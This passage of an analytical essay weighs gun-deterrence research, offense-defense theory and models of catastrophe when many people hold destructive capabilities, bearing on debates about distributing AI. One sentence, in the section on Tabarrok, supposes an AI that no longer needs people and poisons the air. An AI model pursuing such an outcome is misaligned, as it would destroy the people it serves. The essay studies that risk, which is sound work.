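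Donohue, Aneja and Weber (2019) used data up to 2014 and a newer method called synthetic control. Suppose a state has 500 violent crimes per 100,000 people in the year before it adopts a shall-issue law. No other state is quite like it, so the researchers build a stand-in from several states without the law, perhaps half of one, 30% of another and 20% of a third. They choose the shares so that the stand-in's past crime rates match the real state's as closely as possible. Ten years later, the stand-in has 400 violent crimes per 100,000 people and the real state has 456. Crime has fallen in both, but it is 14% higher in the real state, and the researchers attribute the difference to the law.

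Donohue and colleagues applied this method to the states that had adopted the laws and found that violent crime was 13 to 15% higher after ten years than it would otherwise have been. They calculated that the average state would have to roughly double its prison population to offset that increase.

The method works only if nothing else pushed the real state away from its stand-in during those ten years, and critics doubt that it accounted for the main causes of crime in that period. *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy*, a review of studies of this kind, describes a commentary whose authors repeated the analysis and found that violent crime fell in more states than it rose in. The dispute is partly about weighting states by population, which Donohue and colleagues defend as normal practice and their critics reject. The review also notes that Donohue and colleagues found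 no robust link between the laws and homicide, and that another nationwide analysis found that homicide rose in only one of eight states, New Mexico.

RAND, an American research organization, has spent a decade rating the evidence on gun laws in successive editions of *The Science of Gun Policy*, and its ratings have become less favorable to shall-issue laws. RAND's *Effects of Concealed-Carry Laws on Violent Crime* (2020) rated the evidence that these laws may increase violent crime "limited", meaning that at least one sound study found a significant effect and no equally strong study contradicted it. It rated the evidence on homicide "inconclusive". By the third edition, RAND had raised the homicide rating to "supportive", its highest, as lead author Rosanna Smart explained in Arnold Ventures' *Amid Shifting Legal and Political Landscapes*.

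The fifth and final scheduled edition draws on 207 studies, up from 67 in the first, as RAND (2026) announced in January. Napoletano (2026), in *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals*, summarizes its ratings for shall-issue laws:

| Outcome | Evidence that the laws increase it |
|---|---|
| Total homicides | Supportive |
| Firearm homicides | Supportive |
| Overall violent crime | Supportive |
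| Assaults | Moderate |

RAND gives the same top rating to evidence that "stand-your-ground" laws, which expand people's right to use lethal force in public, increase homicides. Those laws make it legally safer to shoot an attacker, so attackers ought to have more to fear. The extra deaths fit Schelling's worry about nervous people who shoot first, although some of the dead may be attackers killed lawfully in self-defense.

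Many states have since gone beyond shall-issue laws and dropped the permit requirement. Parker's *Jumping the Gun* (2026) used monthly reports from thousands of police agencies to study eleven states that did so between 2015 and 2019. In the year after the change, violent crime rose by about 7% and assaults with firearms by about 12%, while assaults with other weapons did not change significantly. This suggests that more quarrels involved guns. Parker found no effect on burglary or theft, so criminals were apparently not switching to crimes that avoid confrontation.

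Gun assaults began to rise after the states passed the laws but before the laws took effect. Parker argues that owners started carrying early, and surveys show that the number of Americans carrying concealed guns grew from about 9 million to 16 million between 2015 and 2019. But the early rise could also point to some other cause. The eleven states were also less urban and less violent than the country as a whole, and one year is a short time.

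### Replies from those who think guns deter

Lott has argued that the number of permits matters more than the date of a law. His *Concealed-Handgun Debate* (1998) found that violent crime fell most in the counties and states that issued the most new permits. *Relationship Between Concealed Carry Licenses and Firearm Homicide* later took the same approach but found that increases in the number of licenses between 2010 and 2017 were associated with more gun homicides a year later. It also found limited evidence that gun homicides led more people to get licenses, which would make guns look more dangerous than they are.

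Lott and Mustard anticipated a different difficulty, which is that people who carry a gun may feel safe enough to walk through neighborhoods they used to avoid, or to go out at hours when they used to stay in. Recorded crime could then rise even though each trip had become safer, and the carriers might think the extra freedom worth the risk. The crime rates above can't rule this out, because they measure crimes per resident rather than per trip.

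Other replies are weaker. Lee Williams of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, objects in *Billionaire-funded 5th edition of RAND’s gun policy report* that a foundation with an anti-gun agenda has paid for RAND's work since 2018. That is a reason to check the work, but Williams identifies no error in the studies. Alan Gottlieb, who founded the Second Amendment Foundation, points out in California Insider's *Gun Safety Violent Crime Drops as More Americans Pack Heat* that a record number of Americans carry guns legally while murder is at a record low. But crime can fall everywhere and still fall less where more people carry, as it did in the example of the state and its stand-in.

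On the whole, the evidence that armed societies are stable is weak, even for guns. Criminals do avoid victims they believe to be armed, but most of the better recent evidence suggests that arming more people somewhat increases violence overall, with real disagreement about homicide. All these studies concern additional gun-carrying in a country that already had many guns, so they can't show what would happen if nobody had any. An effect of 10 or 15% in either direction is also far smaller than the collapse that Wroe imagines when he arms the whole world.

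### Police and courts

American gun owners also live under a government that arrests people. In Lott and Mustard's results, the arrest rate had the most consistent effect on crime, and higher arrest rates went with less crime in every category. They report that felons fear armed victims much more than they fear running into the police, but a robber who gets away from his victim may still face detectives, a trial and prison. In the decision rule, police and courts raise the chance that he suffers for the attack even when the victim could do nothing. They also reduce the need for a victim's relatives to take revenge, which might start a feud.

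A low crime rate among armed Americans therefore can't show that they deter one another. Even advocates of carrying guns credit other causes too. Gordon Smith, a Florida sheriff quoted in California Insider, recommends not only armed citizens but also more police, more arrests and convictions, and meaningful prison sentences.

The same difficulty affects evidence against guns. Parker found that arrests for weapons offenses fell by more than 20% after states dropped the permit requirement, partly because some of the conduct had become legal, but also because officers found it harder to tell who was carrying illegally. Weaker policing, rather than the additional guns, could therefore explain part of the rise in violence. Isolating mutual deterrence would require a heavily armed population with nobody to enforce the law, but even the gold-rush towns had vigilance committees.

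### How much harm one gunman can do

Guns meet the condition of bounded harm far better than they meet the other three. A gunman has to reload and aim at people within range, and the killing stops when he stops. In the deadliest mass shooting in modern American history, in Las Vegas in 2017, a man fired more than 1,000 rounds from a hotel window into a concert crowd and killed 60 people. He then killed himself, so the threat of prison or return fire was never likely to deter him. But the city and the country could still respond afterwards.

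The number of people a gunman can kill depends partly on the weapon's design. RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) reports limited evidence that banning high-capacity magazines, which let a gunman fire longer before reloading, may reduce deaths in mass shootings. An armed bystander may also lower the toll by ending the attack sooner.

When the weapons are guns, deterrence can fail many times without destroying a society. Lott and Mustard put American firearm deaths from homicides and accidents at 19,187 in 1991, about 320 times the toll of the 2017 Las Vegas shooting. Those deaths came from thousands of separate events, each small enough for the police, hospitals and neighbors to deal with. Guns physically limit how many people one attacker can kill, and that limit would remain even if guns deterred nobody.

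## What it means for offense to have the advantage

Critics of distributed AI worry that germs and malicious software lack the physical limits of a gun. Many also argue that offense has the advantage with such weapons because attacking costs less than defending. The idea comes from the study of war between states, where scholars have debated it for almost fifty years. It can mean several things, and even a cheap attack may be unwise to launch.

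### From a rough idea to a ratio

The political scientist George Quester wrote a book on the idea, *Offense and Defense in the International System* (1977). In 1978 Robert Jervis, also a political scientist, gave it its best-known form in an article on why countries that only want to be left alone still end up fighting. Part of his answer was the security dilemma, in which even defensive weapons can alarm other countries. He argued that the dilemma is worst when destroying an enemy's army and taking its land is easier than holding one's own.

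Jervis saw that "easier" could refer to money or to timing. He asked whether a country must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. He also asked whether a country would do better to strike first with the forces it already has or wait to be attacked.

The cost of offsetting an opponent's new forces affects whether an arms race dies down. Suppose two countries can each offset a dollar of the other's new forces by spending 50 cents. If one adds $100 million, the other restores its safety with $50 million, the first replies with $25 million, and the race ends after about $200 million in total spending. If offsetting a dollar takes $1.50, the replies grow to $150 million, then $225 million, and continue until one side runs out of money. Both cases assume that forces bought for defense can also be used to attack, since otherwise the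 other side would have no reason to reply.

Schelling's burglar and householder faced a problem of timing. Jervis's main example was 1914, when European leaders remembered Bismarck's quick victories and believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the other side's mobilization. Trenches and machine guns soon gave defenders an overwhelming advantage, but the leaders had already acted on that belief.

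By the 1990s, critics complained that this theory had no agreed definition of its central term and no way to measure it. In reply, Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998) defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. It treated first-strike advantage separately. If an attacker needs $3 million to overcome $1 million of defenses, the balance is 3:1 and favors the defender. If $1 million of attacking forces overcomes $2 million of defenses, the balance is 1:2 and favors the attacker.

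Some scholars use "offense-dominant" more loosely, for any period when conquest is easier than usual, even if defending still costs less than attacking. Someone who calls a technology offense-dominant in this sense may mean only that it reduces the defender's advantage.

### Two countries with two balances

A 2026 essay from The Course Correct, reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses invented countries to explain why nobody should speak of "the" offense-defense balance. Countryland is flat and exposed, while its neighbor Nationplace is mountainous. Because of the mountains, Countryland would have to spend three times as much to seize half of Nationplace as Nationplace would spend to stop it, so the balance for that invasion is 3:1.

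The balance depends on the attacker's aim and on which country it attacks. Nationplace has too few people to guard all its territory, so if Countryland tried to take the whole country, the balance would be only 1:1. Strengthening the defenses against the smaller invasion could tempt Countryland to try the larger one. A third country, Stateground, has a long, open coast, and attacking it would cost Countryland half as much as defending it would.

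The balance also depends on who attacks. Nationplace has built its army for attack, and it could seize half of Countryland for a sixth of what Countryland would have to spend to prevent it. That balance is 1:6. The essay multiplies the balances in the two directions to get what it calls the compound offense-defense balance:

3:1 × 1:6 = 3:6 = 1:2

The result is below one, so both countries have an incentive to attack, even though Nationplace is well defended. Countryland must spend $3 to overcome each dollar that Nationplace puts into defense, but $6 to stop each dollar that Nationplace puts into attack. Attacking is therefore cheaper for Countryland than defending. Nationplace also gets more for its money from attack, because a dollar of attack forces Countryland to spend twice as much as a dollar of defense would.

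The compound figure shows whether spending on offense or defense achieves more. It does not show whether either government wants the other's land, or what would happen to a government that took some. It also applies only to rivals who could each attack the other. As the essay notes, a lone bioterrorist is always the attacker and the public is always the defender. The public cannot attack someone it has not identified, so the only balance that matters to it is between his attack and its defense. Being much stronger than he is does not improve that balance unless the public can use its strength to block his attack.

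Defending against one country can worsen the balance with another. In the essay, Countryland fortifies its borders, which makes it harder for Nationplace to attack. That balance becomes 1:1, and the compound balance between the two countries becomes a comfortable 3:1. But Stateground has a secret stock of highly contagious germs, which it has never used for fear that they would spread back to its own people. Countryland's fortifications now protect Stateground from that spread, so the compound balance between Countryland and Stateground falls to something like 1:50. The essay tries averaging the two compound balances with a geometric mean (the square root of their product), which gives about 1:4.

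The essay leaves open how to combine such figures, and an average like this can be badly misleading. If Countryland had 99 neighbors at 3:1 and one at 1:50, the geometric mean would be about 2.9:1. Countryland would look safe, but the hundredth neighbor could still destroy it. The same problem arises with the argument that AI will favor defenders in most conflicts.

Geography can matter as much as weapons. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. The Japanese fleet was too small to expect to win far from home, and the American fleet would have weakened crossing the Pacific without strong bases. Both homelands became safer, which is further evidence that security doesn't require parity. The arrangement did less for the Philippines, which Japan could still have taken.

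For the same reasons, it makes little sense to call AI itself offense-dominant. In *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) point out that the same AI system can favor attackers in one field and defenders in another. A program that recognizes patterns can help a security team detect an intruder or help the intruder avoid detection.

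Corsi and colleagues treat society as a whole as the defender, and they think attackers will often have the easier job. An attacker acting alone can exploit a single weakness, whereas a full defense needs many people to cooperate and keep adapting. But budgets and security teams vary across society, and a bank may be able to afford defenses that a village clinic cannot. Corsi and colleagues recognize that people with poor access to AI may be unable to use it to protect themselves. This gives Zuckerberg some support, since wider access would help the clinic, though it would also help the clinic's attackers.

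### Cheap attacks, profitable attacks and attacks that nobody can deter

The robber's decision rule left out the cost of making the attack. If *K* is that cost, an attack is worth making when

*p* × *G* > *q* × *C* + *K*

As before, *p* is the chance that an attack succeeds, *G* is the attacker's gain, *q* is the chance that the attacker suffers for it, and *C* is the severity of that suffering. People who say that offense has the advantage may be making any of three claims about these quantities.

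People who say offense has the advantage may mean that the cost of an attack, *K*, is small compared with what the victim would have to spend on defense. This is what the offense-defense balance measures. A brick costs about a dollar, and a steel shutter that protects a shop window from it may cost $500. Yet most shop windows stay unbroken without shutters, because few people would gain anything from breaking one and those who would may be caught.

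They may instead mean that attacking is profitable, meaning that the left side of the rule is larger than the right. An attack can be profitable even when defense is much cheaper. At a balance of 3:1, an invader who is sure to win and fears no punishment will spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defenses if the land is worth $10 million to him.

The strongest claim is that nobody can deter the attack, meaning that no defense or threat available to the victims would make it a bad choice for the attacker. The robber could be deterred, since bolting down the cash box was enough. An attacker whom nobody can identify, or who has nothing to lose, may be impossible to deter if his attack also takes few resources and is likely to succeed.

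Nuclear weapons are the clearest case in which attacking is easier than defending but still not worthwhile. A country that stopped 99 of 100 warheads might still lose a city to the last one, and no country has defenses that could reliably stop a large attack. Jervis described the result as "a triumph not of the offense, but of deterrence". Attacking makes no sense because the victim would destroy the attacker in return.

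Jervis thought this gave the superpowers most of the benefits of a strong defense. As long as each had enough weapons that would survive a first strike, both could be secure at the same time, and neither had to match every new weapon the other built. He put the cost of deterring a direct attack on the United States at less than 1% of its national product in 1978, much of it spent on spare systems in case some failed. Threats were less convincing when they protected distant allies, because the other side might doubt that a government would risk its own cities to protect an ally.

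A better defense can upset this kind of peace. Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and one of them builds a shield that can stop 100. The shield would do little against a full attack. But if its owner could destroy 900 of the enemy's missiles on the ground in a surprise attack, the shield could stop the remaining 100. The owner now has a reason to strike first, and the enemy has a reason to fire before that happens. This is why The Course Correct names anti-ballistic missiles as a defensive technology that can be very destabilizing.

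Deterrence could make up for the lack of a defense against nuclear weapons because the superpowers met three of its four conditions. Each could retaliate with weapons that survived an attack, each would probably know who had fired, and each had cities and a government to lose. They did not meet the fourth condition, that the harm from an attack be limited. Their experience is evidence that a few states that know one another can deter a terrible attack that is easy to launch, but not that easy attacks are safe in general.

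Among states, a larger advantage for offense does not always make everyone worse off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. States do best when defense has a large advantage, because a small army is then enough to keep the peace. They do worst when offense has a moderate advantage, because they must pay for large armies and still fight large wars. When offense has a very large advantage, war is likely, but it tends to be smaller, quicker and less destructive. This last result gives little reason for reassurance about engineered germs, because an epidemic, unlike a war of conquest, can't be ended quickly by surrender.

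### Why more effort on both sides can help attackers first

If everyone gets better AI, attackers and defenders both become more capable, but their improvements may not cancel out. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, found that the balance can change as both sides put more resources into a conflict, even if they always put in equal amounts.

Their simplest case is an invasion. Ten roads cross a border, and each holds at most 10,000 soldiers. Defenders fight from cover, so each one cancels two attackers. The defending general does not know where the attack will come, so he spreads his army evenly over the roads. The attacking general fills one road with soldiers, then the next.

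With 10,000 soldiers on each side, there are 1,000 defenders on every road. The whole attacking army goes down one road, loses 2,000 soldiers and gets 8,000 through. With 20,000 on each side, there are 2,000 defenders on every road. The attackers fill two roads, lose 4,000 on each and get 12,000 through, so doubling both armies has helped the attacker.

At 50,000 the result is completely different. The defender now has 5,000 soldiers on every road, enough to cancel the 10,000 attackers who can fit there, and nobody gets through. Worked out for these figures, the model gives:

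| Soldiers on each side | Defenders on each road | Attackers who get through | Attackers needed to get 10,000 through | Resulting balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 14,000 | 1.4:1 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 12,000 | 18,000 | 0.9:1 |
| 30,000 | 3,000 | 12,000 | 28,000 | 0.93:1 |
| 40,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 50,000 | 1.25:1 |
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 0 | impossible | none |

The last two columns show how many attackers it would take to get 10,000 past a defending army of a given size. By that measure, the defender has the advantage at first, then the attacker has a slight advantage, and then the defender has it again, though neither side gains a new weapon. An army that can beat one half its size may not be able to do so when both armies are doubled.

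Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. The attacker gains at first because he can choose where to strike and the defender's coverage is thin. But the border has only so many roads, so the defender gains later, when he can hold them all. Their example is the Normandy landings of 1944, when the Allies forced the Germans to spread out by misleading them about where the landings would be. If both armies had been much larger, the Germans might have held every beach they thought plausible. If both had been much smaller, the Allies might have landed too few soldiers to achieve anything.

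The later gain depends on the defender being able to cover every point of attack and hold each one once he has covered it. Missile defense probably fails that test. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider a warship that fires *D* interceptors at *A* incoming missiles. If each interceptor has a chance *P* of destroying its target, and each missile that gets past them has a chance *Q* of hitting the ship, the expected number of hits is

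*Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)<sup>*D*/*A*</sup>

Suppose the ship fires two interceptors at each missile, each interceptor works 80% of the time, and every missile that gets past them hits. Then 4% of the missiles hit the ship, which is four if the attacker fires 100 and 40 if it fires 1,000. Increasing missiles and interceptors in the same proportion keeps helping the attacker, unless the ship could fill the sky with so many interceptors that nothing got past. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that it could, since the interceptors would get in one another's way.

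Progress in AI can have the same effect as larger armies. If both sides have a tool that does ten times as much work for the same money, it is as if both budgets had grown tenfold. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the invasion pattern again in a model of the search for software flaws, but they left attacks with pathogens for future work. They also declined to say whether a shift toward offense makes war more likely, because scholars disagree.

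Their model explains part of the disagreement between Wroe and Zuckerberg. Wroe fears a period of carnage before any stable balance, which resembles the second and third rows of the table. Zuckerberg expects people with superintelligence to harden every system, which resembles the last row. Both could be right at different times. The model cannot show how long the dangerous period would last, or whether defenders facing a particular weapon would ever get past it.

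### Does the balance ever change much?

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok doubts that AI will upset the balance between offense and defense, because earlier technologies seem not to have done so. In 2023 he pointed out that computing power had become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s. Cyberattacks still happen but have not overwhelmed the world, though people in the 1970s might have expected disaster if told that terrorists would one day carry more computing power in their pockets than IBM had ever produced. The cost of reading a human genome has also fallen about a million-fold, without any noticeable rise in biological attacks.

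Tabarrok's main evidence is a graph of the worldwide death rate in war from 1400 to 2013. The rate varies widely from year to year but shows almost no long-run trend. About the same share of people died in 1640, when soldiers fought with swords and horses, as in 1940, when they fought with tanks and aircraft. Tabarrok concludes that anyone who expects AI to be different has a heavy burden of proof. He allows that a threshold may lie ahead, or that AI may be unlike everything before it.

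He also suggests a reason for the stability, though he calls it underdeveloped. He argues that, in practice, all attackers must also defend. An invader has to hold the land he takes, and a hacker has to protect his own computers. If a new technology makes attack easier, everyone gains as an attacker and loses as a defender, so the balance of power may hardly change.

This is a good point about similar rivals, but a steady balance of power does not guarantee safety. Countryland and Nationplace both have to defend as well as attack, and both are still tempted to attack. A technology that strengthened everyone's attack equally could make everyone more nervous without putting anyone ahead.

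Critics of Tabarrok's graph object that war deaths do not measure the offense-defense balance. The First World War is one of the graph's peaks, yet it was notorious for the strength of its defenses. When neither side can break through, a war may go on for years and kill more people than a quick conquest would. Deaths may depend mostly on how many people governments will sacrifice before they give up. Changes of territory would be a better measure, and over the very long run they suggest that offense has had the advantage. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now hold about 30% of the world's land, far more than the four largest political units could have held in the Stone Age.

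Losses to attack can also look small because people avoid what they cannot defend. Online shopping became practical only after mathematicians invented forms of encryption that ordinary people can use and governments cannot easily break. Without that large gain for defense, far less business would have moved online, and thieves might still have taken only a small share of it. Low losses therefore do not show that the balance between offense and defense stayed the same.

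Doubts about measuring the balance between offense and defense count against both people who expect disaster from future AI and people who expect calm. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, was still asking whether there is any meaningful balance that affects how likely and how severe wars are. If scholars cannot settle that for armies, which they have studied for centuries, confident claims about the balance for future AI deserve suspicion.

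A flat trend would not be very reassuring even if the graph measured the right thing. The graph's scale is logarithmic, so swings that look modest are tenfold or hundredfold changes. People who lose everything while offense is temporarily dominant are not helped when the balance recovers. Falling costs may also have no effect until they cross a threshold. If a weapon costs a thousand times what a terrorist can afford, making it ten times cheaper leads to no attacks, but their absence is little evidence of what will happen when he can afford it.

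One critic also thought the graph showed the worst wars getting worse. He largely dropped this claim after a commenter explained that a few enormous wars dominate such data, so a rise in the peaks may be due to chance.

History is also a limited guide to the risk of human extinction, because nobody would have survived to record it. Only the last few generations have had weapons that might destroy civilization, so most of the six centuries on the graph are not evidence about such weapons. This objection does not apply to smaller attacks, which would leave plenty of survivors to record them. Tabarrok is right that terrorists have not been killing thousands of people a year with germs.

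His claim that attackers must also defend is weakest for someone who wants only to destroy. Critics made this point about an AI that no longer needed people and could poison the air without harming itself, but some human attackers are in a similar position. An invader needs defenses because he wants to keep what he takes, while a person who intends to kill strangers and then die has nothing to keep. Stateground kept its germs in storage because it feared for its own people, but an attacker with no one he wants to protect doesn't have that reason to hold back.

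## Deterrence when millions of people hold a destructive capability

People who want to kill strangers and don't mind dying themselves are very rare. A supporter of distributed AI could reasonably object that nobody should set policy around so few people. Whether the objection holds depends on how many people can attack and how much harm one attacker can do.

### The chance that somebody tries

Let *N* be the number of people who could carry out some attack. Let *p* now stand for the chance that any one of them attempts it in a given year. (In the robber's decision rule, *p* was the chance that an attack succeeds.) If each person decides independently, the chance that all of them hold back is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* times. The chance of at least one attempt in the year is therefore

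1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>

Suppose *p*, the average holder's chance of making an attempt in a given year, is one in a million. Nobody knows the true figure for any weapon, and all the inputs here are illustrative. With 1,000 holders, the chance of at least one attempt is 0.1% a year. With a million holders it is 63%, even though the average holder is no more malicious.

Most attempts might fail. If 1% succeed, the chance that one holder causes a catastrophe in a year is one in 100 million, and the same formula gives:

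| Holders | Chance of at least one attempt in a year | Chance of at least one catastrophe in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 1 million | 63% | 1% |
| 10 million | over 99.9% | 9.5% |
| 100 million | over 99.9% | 63% |

Deterrence lowers *p*. Cutting it by half through fear of retaliation would be a large reduction by the standards of ordinary policing, but with 100 million holders the yearly chance of a catastrophe would fall only from 63% to 39%. On average, there would be one catastrophe every two years instead of one every year. To bring the chance down to 1% a year, deterrence would have to dissuade 99 of every 100 people who would otherwise have tried. Even then, the chance of at least one catastrophe over fifty years would be about 39%.

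Halving deaths from gun homicides and accidents in 1991 would have saved about 9,600 Americans, and no single shooting could have wiped out that gain. Halving the rate of catastrophes would also save lives on average, but if a society cannot survive even one catastrophe, the lower rate only delays its destruction.

Threats also cannot keep lowering *p* indefinitely. If 100 of a million holders would attack when nothing held them back, and 99 of them fear prison or retaliation, deterrence stops those 99 and leaves one. Like the robber who didn't care whether he lived, the remaining attacker will hold back only if his attack is likely to fail.

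Supporters of distributed AI can reply that although wide access would let more people attempt an attack, it would also equip defenders to stop more of the attempts. If the number of holders rose from one million to 100 million and *p* did not change, the success rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.01% for the danger to stay the same. Zuckerberg in effect expects an improvement of this kind in computer security. Such a large improvement is possible in principle, but a well-meaning majority does not guarantee it.

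### From a few states to everyone

In 1957 the political scientist Morton Kaplan described six ways in which states might relate to one another. The economist Boulding reviewed his book in *Theoretical systems and political realities* (1958). Five of the systems run roughly from several states of similar size, through two blocs, to a single world nation. In the sixth, the "unit veto system", any actor, however small and weak, "can destroy any other before being destroyed itself". Boulding thought that the prospect of hydrogen bombs in the hands of the smallest nations had inspired it. He noted that no such system had ever existed among states, but that the Colt revolver had apparently produced something like it among individuals for a short time in the Wild West.

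A unit veto system has full parity, since the weakest member is as dangerous as the strongest. But on Schelling's account, peace depends on whether the victim or the victim's friends can strike back, and Boulding's description leaves that open.

Even if retaliation is certain, deterrence works only if every armed state refrains from attacking every year. If each state had a 0.1% chance of attacking in any given year, the chance of at least one attack that year would be 0.9% with the nine states that now have nuclear weapons and 18% with two hundred.

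States at least have a good deal to lose, a point the political scientist James Fearon emphasizes in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). North Korea has less than half South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet Fearon judges that its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The far larger American arsenal has given the United States no noticeable ability to change North Korea's behavior. Fearon expects this kind of deterrence to survive even very advanced AI, because a state can always find another way to hide or deliver its weapons.

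Fearon worries more about individuals, small groups and laboratory accidents than about states. States considering germ or chemical weapons may fear retaliation in kind, and they have the problem of keeping their own people from getting sick. He thinks it is obvious that if AI let individuals everywhere design, build and release a deadly, highly infectious pathogen, "more than one of 8 billion humans would try".

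He offers his ranking of these dangers as a guess, but that particular claim holds even if each person is very unlikely to make an attempt. If all 8.3 billion people whom Wroe imagined arming in Open Forum had the capability, the chance of an attempt in any year would exceed 50% unless *p* were below about one in 12 billion. Having the capability is the harder condition to meet in Fearon's scenario, because a person must be able to make and release the pathogen as well as design it.

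### A bomb that anyone could make

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. In Bostrom's alternative history, a bomb needs only a battery and a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

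In Bostrom's thought experiment, Szilard wants to keep secret that a nuclear bomb can be made from glass and other common materials, but he can't persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which spreads the secret further. If the government closes the physics departments, the displaced students will wonder what the danger was, and some will work it out. If it confiscates glass, pieces will remain scattered across the country for a long time. In Bostrom's optimistic version, many cities are destroyed and the survivors live under strict surveillance. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build another bomb.

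In Bostrom's scenario, many builders acting separately could together destroy civilization. He thinks it plausible that hundreds of people would each destroy at least one city, for reasons including hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity. He uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would act in ways that destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it.

Threats might deter some of the people on his list. An extortionist wants to live to spend the money, and someone acting out of curiosity may be unwilling to face execution. Threats would therefore save some cities, but they would do little against someone who has already accepted being killed. A homeowner can use a gun to stop an intruder, but law-abiding owners of nuclear bombs could not protect a city from one bomb by setting off another.

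Bostrom's story assumes what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition", roughly the world as it is now. Governments cannot reliably watch and stop everyone in their territory, countries have no dependable way to solve global problems together, and people have a wide range of motives. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world moves far enough away from that condition. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall in world output of more than half for over a decade.

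He treats the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The easy bomb is fictional, so it shows only what could happen if someone invented one.

The harm an attack does for the work it takes also matters. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small, bulky nuclear bomb, Bostrom thinks most cities might escape destruction. If the same five could make a germ in that time that would kill billions from a single release, he expects civilization would probably end within a few years. A weapon that kills more people per attack can be just as dangerous with fewer willing attackers. By the same reasoning, he would not be very alarmed by a handful of people who could launch a nuclear strike if only one in a million such people would choose to do it, although powerful holders may have their own reasons to attack.

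### How many people might be able to do it

John Sotos, a physician with the California National Guard, tried to estimate the number of capable people. He was interested in why astronomers have found no sign of other civilizations, and he suspected that advanced biotechnology might end them. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used the formula above with *E* for the number of holders and *P* for the yearly chance that each one attacks. He assumed that the holders act independently, that neither number changes, and that the first attack always succeeds and ends civilization. The chance of surviving *y* years is then

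(1 − *P*)<sup>*E* × *y*</sup>

When *P* is small, the chance that civilization has ended reaches 50% after about 0.7 / (*E* × *P*) years. Sotos counted only two holders of nuclear weapons, the leaders of the United States and Russia. If each had about a one in 2,900 chance per year of starting a war that ended civilization, civilization would have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years.

To estimate the number for biotechnology, he searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for articles on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. He found more than 1.5 million author names, of which about 180,000 appeared on at least five articles. He used these authors as a stand-in for people who might be able to exploit some future civilization-ending technique. He acknowledged that far fewer people were engineering organisms at the time.

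With 180,000 holders, his formula gives:

| Yearly chance that each holder attacks | Years until the chance of an attack reaches 50% |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 4 |
| 1 in 10 million | 39 |
| 1 in 100 million | 385 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3,850 |

Sotos predicted that human civilization would typically last decades to centuries, which corresponds to the middle rows. The last column varies a thousandfold because *P* does, and *P* can't be estimated by counting scientists. His calculation is more useful for showing how reliable people would have to be. For civilization to have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, each of the 180,000 people could have at most about a one in 260 million chance of attacking each year.

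The risk is also worth worrying about well before the chance of disaster reaches 50%. With 10,000 holders and a *P* of one in 10 million, it would take about 700 years to reach 50%, but only ten years to reach 1%. If the number of holders grows by even 1% a year, a 600-year estimate shortens to about 190 years.

Other parts of the model make its results too pessimistic. Every attack in it succeeds, although real attacks often fail. Sotos accounts for defenses only by saying that they would reduce the number of people able to end civilization. He argues that inventing a cure is not enough, because people must also detect the attack, manufacture perhaps billions of doses and distribute them before the disease takes hold. These difficulties are a good reason to doubt that defenses would always work, but defenses might still stop some attacks.

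*P* includes accidents and incompetence as well as malice. Sotos points to a pandemic in the late 1970s that came from an organism preserved in a laboratory. Punishment may make laboratory workers more careful, but it cannot deter a mistake the way it deters a decision to attack.

Sotos also summarizes an earlier model by J. Cooper in which humanity lasts 8,000 years before extinction, but whose assumptions imply a catastrophe almost immediately. Ten billion people, increasing by 2% a year, each have a one in 10 million chance per year of releasing a germ that kills half the population on average. That works out to about 1,000 releases in the first year alone. Cooper counted humanity as extinct only when fewer than 4,000 people were left, so for most of the 8,000 years there would presumably be only a small number of survivors.

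### What the formula leaves out

Real attackers influence one another. Bostrom suggests that once somebody had destroyed a city with an easily made bomb, more people would think of doing the same. Attackers may also belong to the same group, so a thousand members of a cult might all act on a single decision.

Such connections make attempts come in clusters. A million holders, each with a *p* of one in a million, make one attempt a year on average. If the attempts always came ten at a time, there would be one cluster about every ten years, and the chance of any attempt in a given year would drop from 63% to 9.5%. But ten attacks together might overwhelm hospitals that could have coped with one. A failed first attack could make later ones less likely, if frightened governments reacted as Alexander expects.

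*p* also depends partly on the weapon, though the formula treats it as a fact about people alone. Many people who feel a murderous impulse would not spend a year learning laboratory methods to act on it. Suppose one person in 10,000 wishes to cause a catastrophe, and one in 100 of those would persist through a year of difficult work. *p* is then one in a million. If AI reduced the work to an afternoon, nearly everyone with the wish might go ahead, and *p* would rise almost a hundredfold without anyone becoming more malicious.

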